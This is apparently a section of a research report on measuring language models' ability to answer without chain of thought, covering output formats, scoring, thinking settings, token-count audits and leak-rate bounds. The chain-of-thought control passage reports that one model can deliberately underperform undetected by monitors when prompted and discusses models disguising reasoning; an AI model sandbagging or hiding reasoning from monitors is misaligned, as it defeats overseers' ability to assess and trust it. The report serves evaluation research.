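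*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the loss comes mainly from enforcing the format rather than asking for it. On 200 GSM8K problems with thinking off, asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or raised them, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The request hurt Qwen3-8B much more in the study by Lee and colleagues, which may be partly because that study used harder problems, which need longer working.

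Nguyen and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on tasks including GSM8K and AIME 2026. They found that accuracy was as high or higher with enforcement when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. Their scoring probably explains some of the disagreement. They count a right answer as wrong if software can't extract it from the required format, so enforcement raises scores by fixing malformed replies. Lee and colleagues give credit for a right answer in any format. In their runs, enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

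So evaluators have no standard correction to apply, and even related models can behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano lost 59.4 points on math when Lee and colleagues enforced XML, another structured format. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and enforcement. Someone who saw only GPT-5.4-nano's score might conclude that it was bad at math.

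In a direct-answer test, the accuracy lost to the format is the difference between scores when the model replies with a plain number and when it fills in a schema with only an answer field, with no steps allowed in either run. The studies by Lee and by Nguyen don't make this comparison, because their models could reason before answering. The accuracy lost to missing steps is the difference between scores for free replies with working and for plain numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 45 points this way on Greenblatt's competition problems, where no schema was used. A better format could not recover all of such a loss. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that models limited to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only a restricted class of problems, roughly those that a fixed-depth circuit can handle.

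### Scoring truncated, empty and unparseable replies

A scorer that only looks for the right number cannot distinguish between several kinds of failure. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), models given no formatting instructions solved 77–85% of GSM8K problems but produced no valid JSON, so a scorer that required JSON would have given them all zero. Lee and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their first scorer rejected "10%" where the answer key had 10, and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where it had "3,5,7". When they switched to a language model as judge, the average drop in math scores from formats fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

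In a no-reasoning test, a lenient judge may accept "322 - 57" as a correct answer because it equals 265. It is safer to record separately whether the answer is right and whether the model followed the no-reasoning condition. The provider's stop reason helps with this. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists different values for a finished reply, a reply that reached the length limit and a refusal. Refusals arrive as successful responses, so a script that doesn't check the stop reason would score them as wrong answers.

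| Reply to the pens problem | How to score it |
|---|---|
| "265 pens", finished | Right, with a formatting slip |
| "322 - 57", finished | Condition broken, even if the judge accepts the value |
| "26", stopped at the cap | Truncated, so run it again with a larger cap |
| Empty, stopped at the cap, with hidden reasoning recorded | Condition broken, after checking the record |
| Empty, finished, no hidden reasoning | No answer, so count it as wrong |
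| Refusal | Report separately |

The scorer should never treat a truncated number as an answer, such as the "26" in the table, which is the start of 265. The cap should also be slightly longer than the longest answer, because a complete answer that exactly fills it may be marked as truncated.

Empty replies need checking because their token counts may mislead. In the forum thread *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a user reports that OpenAI's Chat Completions interface withholds visible text cut short by the token cap and counts it as reasoning. If so, a model that had only started a long explanation would appear to have used hidden reasoning. Rerunning the problem with a larger cap would show whether visible text appears.

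Some replies will remain unusable, and the evaluator can show how much they matter by reporting the range of possible scores. Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems. It follows the no-reasoning condition on 850 of them, getting 400 right and 450 wrong, and breaks it on the other 150, so its compliance rate is 85%. Dropping the 150 gives a score of 47%, but the model's direct-answer accuracy on all 1,000 problems could be anywhere from 40%, if it would have failed all 150, to 55%, if it would have solved them all.

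## Experiments on switching off thinking in reasoning models

A reasoning model generates a block of thinking before its reply, and a strict format for the reply may not affect that block. Many of the settings that developers provide to control thinking only reduce it. Even the settings that remove it let the model work through the problem in the reply.

### What the settings control

Switching off thinking stops the model from generating a separate thinking block. OpenAI's setting for this is a reasoning effort of "none", and Anthropic's is "disabled" thinking. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes thinking as intermediate work that would otherwise be "compressed into the response itself or skipped". A no-reasoning test needs the model to skip that work, but switching off thinking doesn't guarantee that it will. Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of a guide to thinking,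 similarly warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash's reply may still contain text that reads like reasoning when thinking is off.

A thinking budget limits how many tokens a model can spend on thinking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, developers can set the budget anywhere from 128 to 32,768 tokens. The model may use fewer tokens than the budget allows, but Google Cloud also describes the budget as flexible, so the model may use more. Even the smallest budget is far too large for a no-reasoning test, because a model could write "14 × 23 = 322, 322 − 57 = 265" in about 20 tokens and have room left to check it.

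Effort levels, such as "low" and "high", are looser still. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes them as "relative allowances for thinking rather than strict token guarantees", and Anthropic calls effort soft guidance. The model determines how much thinking to do on each request, and Google Cloud advises developers to expect some replies without any thinking, whatever level they choose. A low level can therefore produce some runs with thinking and some without, which the evaluator has to separate afterwards.

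With an open-weight model, an evaluator can also fill in the thinking block in advance, which is called a prefill. The chat template, the pattern of markers that software puts around each message, includes markers that open and close the thinking block. The evaluator writes both markers, with nothing or a short fixed sentence between them, and the model continues from there. This prevents the model from reasoning inside the block, but it can still reason in the text it writes after the closing marker.

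### Which models have an off switch

According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 was the first OpenAI reasoning model to support "none", the setting that switches reasoning off, and it uses "none" by default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists "none" as an option for GPT-6 Sol but not for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, and advises developers to use "low" where "none" is missing.

The table shows the settings for the three companies' recent models and a few older ones.

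| Developer | Thinking can be turned off | Thinking can't be turned off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 to 4.8, Sonnet 5; Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 at "high" effort or below; Sonnet 5.5 through a special setting | Opus 5.5; Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos Preview |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash to 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen |

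The most capable models in each family tend to lack a setting to turn off thinking. OpenAI can run GPT-6 Astra without reasoning and discusses the results in its system card, but has no current plans to offer that setting to customers, so outside evaluators have to approximate it.

Unusually, Sonnet 5.5 rejects "disabled" but accepts "between_tools", which turns off the thinking before a reply at "high" effort or below. If the evaluator supplies no tools, the response contains only text, so on a math problem this setting has the same effect as disabling thinking.

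Several of Google's models have a "minimal" thinking level, which doesn't guarantee that thinking is off. *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of Google's thinking guide, says that a Gemini 3 Flash model at "minimal" probably won't think, but might. The Gemini 4 models don't have this level, so the lowest an evaluator can request is "low".

Anthropic's guide also says that a developer can force Claude to begin with a tool call and that, where the API accepts this, the response has no thinking block. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have no switch for turning off thinking, accept it, so this may be a workaround for them. An evaluator could force the model to call a tool whose only input is an integer, and that integer would be close to a direct answer. The tokens that name the tool would come first, but the evaluator fixes those. Anthropic has blocked this method on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the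 5.1 and 5.2 versions of Fable and Mythos. Fable 5.1 also rejects prefills, as Anthropic's *Migration guide* confirms, so evaluators can only use instructions and low effort to limit its thinking.

### Settings that change without warning

A wrong setting often produces an error, which is the best outcome for an evaluator. For example, Opus 5 returns an error if a request turns thinking off at "xhigh" or "max" effort. Anthropic also lets a program check whether a model accepts "disabled" before sending a request.

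Setting every option explicitly is safer than relying on defaults, which can differ between models and even between one company's services. A request to Opus 4.8 that leaves out the thinking setting gets a reply without thinking, but the same request to Opus 5 turns thinking on. Someone who ran an old script on both models could report a large gain in direct-answer ability that came from chain of thought. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists thinking as off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whereas Google Cloud lists an automatic budget of up to 8,192 tokens for the same model.

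A gateway that relays requests to several companies can also change the thinking setting. Vercel, which runs such a gateway, warns that its common effort scale may not match Google's thinking levels. The evaluator should therefore record both the level in the original request and the level that reaches Google.

On OpenAI's models, developers can set the temperature and request token probabilities only when thinking is switched off with the effort setting "none". Both options are useful in a direct-answer test. With token probabilities, an evaluator could check whether a model that wrote "255" had given "265" almost as much probability. Greenblatt resampled Gemini 3 Pro at a different temperature, but an evaluator can't do that with GPT-6 Astra or get its token probabilities.

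According to Google's guide, the cap on output tokens includes thinking tokens, as it does at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's other documentation left this unclear.

### The NoThinking experiment

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a reasoning model has to skip its thinking block. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen-32B on reasoning text written by the larger DeepSeek-R1.

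In the "NoThinking" runs, Ma and colleagues prefilled the thinking block with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking.", closed the block and let the model continue. In the "Thinking" runs, the model filled the block itself. They tested both conditions on competition math, programming and formal theorem proving. They could not do the same with closed models because they had no way to edit the block.

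They scored the runs with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right. If a model produces *n* samples for a problem and *c* of them are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. The score for a test is the average over its problems. With 2 right answers in 10 samples, pass@1 is 20% but pass@5 is about 78%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and it is the relevant figure for a direct-answer test.

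Without a length limit, NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than Thinking. It matched Thinking on theorem proving at every *k*. On the math and programming tests, it scored lower at pass@1 but caught up at the largest *k*.

Ma and colleagues then gave both methods similar token budgets. When a run reached its budget, they closed the thinking block if it was still open, added "Final Answer:" and made the model answer immediately. On AMC 2023 problems with a 700-token budget, NoThinking scored 51.3% and Thinking scored 28.9%. At around 3,500 tokens, Thinking scored higher at pass@1.

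After the dummy block, the model wrote a step-by-step solution and then an answer, so 51.3% is not a direct-answer score. The 700-token comparison is therefore between two ways of using written reasoning. Thinking probably did badly because a long search is of little use if it is cut off early, while a plain worked solution is more likely to fit. On LiveCodeBench, the programming test, skipping the block hardly reduced the number of tokens, so most of the writing must have moved to the reply.

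The same method would produce a real direct-answer test if the budget were set to zero. The evaluator would close the dummy block and put "Final Answer:" immediately after it. The model would have no room to write a solution before the label, and requiring a number-only answer could stop it from writing one afterward.

The "thinking off" runs in the format experiments described earlier were likewise tests of no-thinking mode, and their scores aren't direct-answer scores either.

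### Models that start thinking again

A worked solution is at least shorter than a full chain of reasoning. But models sometimes return to their usual long reasoning after the evaluator has closed the block. What happens next falls into three categories:

- No thinking: the model goes straight to its answer or to an ordinary solution.
- Explicit thinking: it opens a new thinking block.
- Implicit thinking: it explores, checks and backtracks in the reply, without any marker.

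A simple search for the marker finds explicit thinking, but implicit thinking is harder to detect because the evaluator has to read the reply or at least measure its length. A run in the "no thinking" category can still break the no-reasoning condition because the ordinary solution may contain all the steps.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, measured how often a model resumed thinking while writing its answer. To switch off thinking, they used nearly the same sentence as Ma and colleagues, and they drew 256 samples per problem on four math tests. The model resumed thinking in 42.6% of runs on AIME 2024, 22.2% on AMC 2023, 19.7% on OlympiadBench and 9.4% on MATH500. They don't give separate rates for explicit and implicit thinking, though their description fits implicit thinking best.

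Zhang and colleagues conclude that models resume thinking more often on harder tests. The rate was highest on AIME, the hardest of the four tests, and lowest on MATH500, the easiest. The exception is OlympiadBench, which had a slightly lower rate than AMC even though it was harder for the models in the study.

With all runs included, the model solved 73.33% of the AIME 2024 problems (22 of 30) at least once in 256 attempts. Without the runs in which it resumed thinking, it solved 46.66% (14 of 30). The average across the four tests fell from 84.98% to 74.98%. Removing runs also leaves fewer attempts per problem, which would lower the score somewhat even if resumed thinking gave no advantage.

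This kind of leakage especially distorts time-horizon estimates, which depend on where accuracy falls as problems get longer and harder. Resumed thinking raises accuracy most on the hardest problems, so accuracy would fall later than it should, and the model would appear able to do more work internally than it can.

The remaining runs weren't direct answers either. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and average output length for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that they had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs:

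| Test | Accuracy with thinking | Tokens | Accuracy with no-thinking prompt | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.0% | 12,328 | 27.7% | 3,546 |
| OlympiadBench | 59.3% | 8,606 | 39.3% | 1,536 |
| AMC 2023 | 83.4% | 7,530 | 60.2% | 1,268 |
| MATH500 | 94.6% | 4,071 | 82.8% | 729 |
| GSM8K | 91.6% | 1,732 | 86.7% | 260 |

The model wrote an average of 3,546 tokens per AIME problem with its thinking supposedly finished, although each answer is only a whole number from 0 to 999. On GSM8K's grade-school problems it wrote an average of 260. Its 86.7% score on GSM8K is respectable for brief chain of thought, but it is almost no evidence of what the model can do without writing steps.

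Training can make a model resume thinking even when the prompt includes a closed thinking block. Zhang and colleagues trained models with the no-thinking sentence in place and penalized long outputs only once accuracy was high enough, so that the models would think only when they needed to. The 7B model then resumed thinking in 81.5% of AIME runs and 0.3% of GSM8K runs. This benefits ordinary users by keeping replies to easy questions short, but it also means that a template that suppressed thinking in one version of a model may stop working in the next. The trained model's GSM8K outputs still averaged 243 tokens, so nearly every reply may have contained written steps even though the model rarely resumed thinking.

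*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Zhu and Li (2025), reports that the type of training affects compliance. In the studies it cites, models trained with reinforcement learning often reason even when the prompt explicitly tells them to answer directly, while models that learned to reason by imitating examples consistently follow such instructions. "Consistently" seems too strong for hard problems, because DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned by imitation, often resumed thinking on AIME in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

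### How Greenblatt handled Gemini

Greenblatt wanted direct answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but neither model lets users turn thinking off. Lowering their thinking settings would not have been enough, because the smallest budget for 2.5 Pro still allows 128 tokens of reasoning and Google lists only "low" and "high" for 3 Pro.

As a workaround, Greenblatt combined a prefill sent through OpenRouter with twenty worked examples, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back. The prefill and examples discourage thinking, and the marking rule keeps answers that still come with reasoning from raising the score. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to avoid overstating what the models can do. The reported score is then the share of runs in which the model returned no reasoning and answered correctly.

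Greenblatt's rule also depends on the evaluator seeing the reasoning. By default, Google gives developers only the final output, with summaries of the thinking available on request. A run could include thinking that never appears in the text of the response, so the evaluator should reject runs with a nonzero count of thinking tokens as well as runs with visible reasoning.

Google Cloud says that thinking isn't guaranteed on every request, which helps explain why Greenblatt could get immediate answers from Gemini 3 Pro by resampling. Evaluators who resample should report how many runs they discarded, especially on hard problems, where Zhang and colleagues found that a model is most likely to resume thinking.

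### The recall prompt for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra also doesn't let outside users turn off thinking, but it was much easier to handle. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* described a test of the model on 37 problem sets, including arithmetic, grade-school math and competition math. Thirty-one need a single-token answer, and the other six need longer output, such as code.

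The evaluators set reasoning effort to "low", the lowest setting Astra accepts, and added a system prompt that they credit to the researcher Neel Nanda. The prompt begins with "You are operating in immediate-recall mode." It then forbids planning, verifying, reconsidering and using scratch space. It ends with "Emit the final answer as the very first token of your reply and stop."

They report "essentially perfect compliance", meaning that the model generated no hidden reasoning tokens. For the single-token tasks, this rules out nearly everything the no-reasoning condition forbids, provided that the token count is accurate and the scorer accepts only the first token. For the tasks with longer output, it rules out only hidden reasoning, and a model can still reason in the visible output, for example in the comments of a program it is writing.

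OpenAI makes the same distinction about its own tests of Astra without reasoning. It reports that the model can do far more without chain of thought than its predecessors could, including on tasks where the reasoning can't move into tool calls or the final output, such as a task that requires an immediate numeric answer. Math problems with short answers are therefore among the better tests of a no-reasoning condition.

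The evaluators took one sample per question because Astra doesn't allow a temperature setting. They saw almost no variation in its outputs, though they had not tried other ways to vary them. One sample per question is enough to estimate average accuracy on a large set, and the 897 competition problems give a margin of error of about 3 points at most. But one sample can't show whether Astra gets a particular problem right every time or only half the time, or whether that problem occasionally triggers thinking.

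The test also doesn't show whether the low effort setting or the prompt suppressed the thinking. Low effort alone may have been enough on many questions, since Astra produces empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt alone may also have been enough, since OpenAI describes Astra as better at following instructions than its earlier models. Running the same problems with low effort alone, and with the prompt at medium and high effort, would separate the two effects.

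Checking whether the recall prompt changes the answers would be even more useful. The prompt might lead the model to guess when it could have calculated internally, because the word "recall" suggests looking something up. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept both "none" and "low". An evaluator could test one of them at "none" with a plain request for a number, then with the recall prompt at both "none" and "low". If the prompt lowered accuracy at "none", Astra's score would probably be an underestimate. If accuracy was the same in all three tests, that would be a good reason to trust the method on Astra, although the models differ.

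### Control over the chain of thought

One reason a prompt works so well on Astra, when reinforcement-learning models often ignore such requests, may be that Astra has much more control over its hidden reasoning. OpenAI measures this control with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains that follow the instruction.

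In reasoning chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of such chains, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. OpenAI compares chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control and Astra tends to write shorter ones, which could otherwise have explained some of the improvement. OpenAI found that compliance increased consistently across all three question sets and all eight types of instruction.

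One example comes close to a no-reasoning test. The models had to name an official known as the "masked man on the white horse", and were told not to reason about the question but to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 discussed the instruction and then reasoned about possible answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the same more briefly. Astra's hidden text described a sunlit wooden desk with a ceramic mug and contained no work on the problem, yet its answer was right. The run would still break the no-reasoning condition, because the model chose those tokens itself, but it shows that Astra can keep a question out of its chain of thought when told to.

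The rise in controllability from 16.1% to 60.9% makes prompt-based suppression more credible for Astra than for earlier models. But the 60.9% doesn't estimate how often a recall prompt works, because CoT-Control mostly tests whether a model can reason in an unusual style for hundreds of tokens, while a recall prompt only requires it not to start reasoning. That is probably easier, which would explain how compliance can be almost perfect when controllability is only 60.9%.

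Greater control also creates a problem for evaluators, because a model that can shape its hidden text on request might be able to disguise useful reasoning as something harmless. OpenAI looked for this and found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. It did find that Astra can deliberately underperform without monitors catching it when a prompt tells it to. A recall prompt contains no such instruction, so this isn't evidence that Astra's direct answers are worse than they could be, but it does mean that a short or empty chain of thought can't by itself rule out deliberate underperformance.

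OpenAI does not know why Astra's controllability rose. It is quite confident that changes to the model's design are not the cause, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training. Unlike in earlier models, controllability increased markedly during reinforcement learning, and the increase correlated with Astra's growing ability to answer without reasoning. A later version or another company's model could therefore respond differently to the same prompt. Anthropic found that requests to answer without deliberating did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. An evaluator who tries the recall prompt on Fable 5.2 should start at low effort and measure compliance before collecting any scores.

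## What API records show about hidden reasoning

An outside evaluator can't read a closed model's hidden reasoning. To find out whether any took place, they have to rely on the records returned with each answer and on how long the answer took.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What the evaluator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Count of reasoning tokens | Whether the model reasoned, and for how long | That the provider counts every hidden token, and that no service in between drops the number |
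| Billed output tokens | Hidden tokens missing from the reasoning count | That the total matches what the model generated |
| Response time | Long hidden reasoning | That delays have no other cause, such as a queue |
| Stop reason | That the model reached its token cap before it finished answering | That the cap covers hidden tokens, and that the provider labels cut-off replies correctly |

The evaluator measures response time directly, while everything else in the table comes from the provider. These records matter most for models that don't let users turn thinking off. OpenAI now lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol among the models that reject a reasoning effort of "none", so anyone testing them has to discourage reasoning with a prompt and then check the usage record for zero reasoning tokens.

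### Token counts and thinking blocks

OpenAI and Anthropic both report hidden reasoning as a separate token count within the output total. In Anthropic's sample record, 312 of 348 output tokens are thinking tokens. The count covers the full reasoning, even when the developer receives only a summary or no text. According to *Class*, an entry in Anthropic's Ruby library reference, the software gets this count by splitting the reasoning text into tokens again, so it can be off by a few tokens. The count also includes the markers around the thinking block, so even a very short thought should give a count above zero.

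Claude's response includes a thinking block when the model thinks and omits it otherwise. According to Anthropic's guide to thinking, the text inside the block is empty by default on the newest models. A script that searches for readable thinking would then report perfect compliance whatever the model did. It should search for the block itself and for the separate "redacted" type, which holds reasoning that Anthropic has encrypted for safety reasons.

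Some interfaces leave out the reasoning count, but the evaluator can often recover it by subtracting the prompt and reply tokens from the total. *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer* shows a record with 15 prompt tokens, 18 reply tokens and a total of 175, so the other 142 were probably hidden reasoning. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, van der Straeten did the same subtraction for a request that Gemini 3 Flash transcribe an image and found 2,298 unexplained tokens. An outdated version of Google's software had no field for them. Another call returned no visible text but used 6,109 hidden tokens.

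### When a zero is wrong

The clearest cases of reasoning being wrongly counted as zero come from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that other companies host. In *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*, a customer of the hosting company Groq shows a response that contains reasoning text but reports 0 reasoning tokens. Groq's staff replied that the fault seemed to be on their end. *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?* describes the same mismatch on Google's cloud service. Users noticed the errors because both hosts returned the reasoning text. If a provider that withholds the text made the same mistake, the usage record would look the same as one for a direct answer.

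A relay such as OpenRouter can also fail to return a model's reasoning. Greenblatt used OpenRouter for the Gemini models in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, and warns of a small chance that the scores are much too high because the model sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter didn't pass the reasoning on.

Some reasoning-token counts are accurate but coarse. A user who tested GPT-5 in *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens* (2025) found that reasoning tokens appeared in steps of 64. With a cap of 63 tokens the record showed 0 reasoning tokens, and with a cap of 64 it showed 64. GPT-5 could therefore use up to 63 reasoning tokens while the record showed 0, and about 20 are enough to write out the pens problem. In another test in the thread, a reply capped at 200 tokens broke off mid-sentence, but the record showed only 180 tokens, 64 of them reasoning.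 Rounding down from 84 reasoning tokens to 64 would account for the missing 20.

OpenAI's API seems to report reasoning tokens in smaller increments for later models. A July 2026 thread titled *Gpt-5.6* on OpenAI's forum lists calls to GPT-5.6 Terra with 11 and 13 reasoning tokens. An evaluator can check the increment for any model by letting it reason briefly on some easy prompts. If every nonzero count is a multiple of 64, a count of zero is weak evidence that the model did not reason.

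In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, one user claims that GPT-5.4 reasons even when reasoning effort is set to "none" and that OpenAI doesn't count the first 128 tokens. The user gives no measurement to support this, and nobody else in the thread confirms it.

API records can also overcount reasoning. In *GPT-5 on "minimal"* (2025), a user sent GPT-5 the same request with different token caps. At 400 and 600 tokens, the reply was empty and the record listed every token as reasoning. At 700, the full reply arrived and the record listed 508 output tokens, none of them reasoning. This fits the earlier report that OpenAI counts cut-off text as reasoning, so a nonzero reasoning count on a truncated run doesn't prove that the model reasoned.

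Stop reasons can also be unreliable. The GPT-5 reply that broke off mid-sentence had the status "completed" and no explanation. In the same user's tests, the stop reason for the smaller GPT-5-mini correctly showed the token cap.

### Checking the count against the bill

OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* confirms that billed output includes reasoning tokens, so an evaluator can subtract the reported reasoning tokens and the visible answer tokens from the output total to find how many remain. The "hello world" request to o4-mini described earlier used 214 output tokens, with 192 for reasoning and 4 for the answer, leaving 18. GPT-5's complete reply was billed at 508 tokens, of which 499 were visible, leaving 9.

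Such small remainders are probably formatting tokens, which OpenAI counts even though the user doesn't see them. But 18 tokens is nearly enough for the working of the pens problem. To tell the difference, an evaluator could ask the model to repeat a number, such as 265, under the same settings. This needs no working, so any remainder should be formatting. If the remainder is larger on math problems, and grows as they get harder, the model is probably reasoning.

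When Gemini 2.5 Flash had different prices with and without thinking, the price per output token also showed which mode Google had applied. In *Are the thinking tokens counted in the output price for 2.5 Flash?*, a user quotes Google's prices at the time as $0.60 per million output tokens without thinking and $3.50 with it.

The account balance provides a cruder check. Van der Straeten used it to estimate that one Gemini call cost about $0.05, when the visible tokens should have cost about $0.001. At the same price per token as the visible reply, the 2,298 hidden tokens would have raised the cost to only about $0.003, so they can't explain the difference unless they were far more expensive. Perhaps the expected price was wrong or the balance included other charges.

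The bill can be badly wrong even when the reasoning count is right. The chess benchmark operator who started the GPT-5.6 thread asked for a single move and received four characters. The record listed 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens, and OpenAI charged for the larger number. Users worked out a formula that fits these records. Each response divides its reasoning into pieces, and after each piece OpenAI's software seems to add the running total of reasoning to the output count again. In one test with 3,624 reasoning tokens in 7 pieces and a 4-character answer, the formula predicts

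4 + 3,624 + 3,624 × (7 + 1)/2 = 18,124,

which is exactly what OpenAI reported. OpenAI's support staff passed the case to a specialist team.

This fault wouldn't make a direct answer look like a leak. If there are no reasoning tokens, the running totals are all zero and the output count includes only the answer and its formatting. A real leak would look larger in the output count than it was. The operator found that for o3, an older model, the fault switched on within four minutes on May 29, 2026, with no change to the requests. An evaluator should therefore run the repeat-a-number control throughout the test, since a single run at the start could miss such a change.

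### Checking the count against the clock

The chess operator decided which token count to believe by timing the calls. Generating all 466,818 tokens in 226 seconds would have required a speed of about 2,000 tokens per second. The reasoning count implied a plausible 60 to 92 tokens per second for all 715 GPT-5.6 calls. Response time also had a correlation of 0.92 with the reasoning count.

At about 60 to 90 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning would take 11 to 17 seconds, which is hard to miss when the answer is a single word. Twenty tokens would take only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, about as long as an ordinary network delay. Long reasoning can therefore be detected from the response time of a single run, but a short written calculation, such as one subtraction, can't.

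Comparing average response times can help detect hidden reasoning if it is common. Suppose response times vary with a standard deviation of 1 second and an evaluator compares 540 runs on hard problems with 540 on easy ones. The difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 0.06 seconds. If every hard run included 0.3 seconds of extra work, the evaluator would see it easily. If only a tenth of them did, the averages would differ by 0.03 seconds, which is too little to detect. The evaluator should alternate easy and hard problems so that a busy hour on the provider's servers doesn't affect only one group.

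### Providers that might misreport on purpose

Research on auditing token counts mostly addresses the worry that providers will report too many tokens, rather than too few. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes providers that report more tokens than the model generated from those that pad the reasoning with useless text. Providers have little commercial reason to report zero tokens for reasoning they could charge for. This makes a deliberate false zero less likely, but doesn't reduce the chance of an accidental one.

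The proposed audits are also better suited to detecting inflated bills than to checking whether a model reasoned before answering. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer alone. This can flag a bill that is far too high for the question, but a bare "265" doesn't show whether the model wrote "322" first. *CoIn* (2025) describes a more direct audit, in which the provider turns its hidden tokens into fingerprints that a trusted third party can count and compare with the answer. It detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts.

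*Token Inflation* (2026) shows how a dishonest provider could evade audits such as CoIn. By reusing or inventing plausible reasoning, a provider could inflate its token counts by 1,469% on average without being caught by CoIn. The paper concludes that independent verification would require tying the counts to trusted execution, meaning hardware or software that the provider can't alter unnoticed. Without that, records showing zero reasoning tokens for every answer are evidence only to the extent that the evaluator trusts the provider.

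### The multi-hop test on GPT-6 Astra

Subramani tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. Subramani ran each prompt at least 20 times per model, for a total of 540 samples per model, and gives three reasons for believing that Astra did no reasoning in text: the reasoning token counts were zero, the output contained no reasoning, and Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong.

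Unlike the zeros, the wrong answers are informative even without trusting OpenAI's records. Four of the prompts illustrate this. Each starts from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in that inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The prompts differ in how they identify the city.

| How the prompt identifies the city | Samples per model | Astra | Sol |
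|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 20 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20 | 20% | 0% |

If Astra had written out the steps, it would probably have answered all four versions correctly almost every time. On the Einstein version it was right in only 4 of 20 runs, so at most 4 runs could have contained successful reasoning. Its accuracy on the Belgrade version doesn't rule out hidden reasoning, because a model that reasoned in every run would also score 100%. But models tend to resume thinking on harder problems, so hidden reasoning should have been most common on the versions where Astra did worst. Decoding a cipher takes many small steps, and neither model ever decoded one in Subramani's set.

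This argument assumes that Astra can solve the questions when it reasons, which an evaluator could check by running the same prompts with reasoning allowed. The argument also does not rule out partial leaks, such as Astra writing down the name of the river and then getting the airport wrong.

### How many leaks could have gone unseen

Even if the counts are accurate, 540 zeros don't prove that the leak rate is zero. If each run leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no leaks in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n* (the rule of three).

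For Subramani's 540 Astra samples, the bound is 3/540, or about 0.56%. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a recall prompt at low effort and found no reasoning tokens in any of the 71,000 samples from its filler-text experiments, which gives a bound of about 0.004%.

A leak rate of 0.56% would hardly affect a score. If reasoning doubled accuracy from 45% to 90%, the leaks would add about a quarter of a percentage point.

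Both bounds assume that every run has the same chance of leaking. If leaks depend mainly on the prompt, repeating a prompt 20 times adds little information. Subramani's test is then closer to a sample of 24 prompts, and the bound for a new prompt would be about 12%. The 71,000 samples also repeat the same questions with different amounts of filler, and most of them aren't math. The competition math set has 897 problems, so counting each problem once gives a bound for math of about 0.33%, which is still low.

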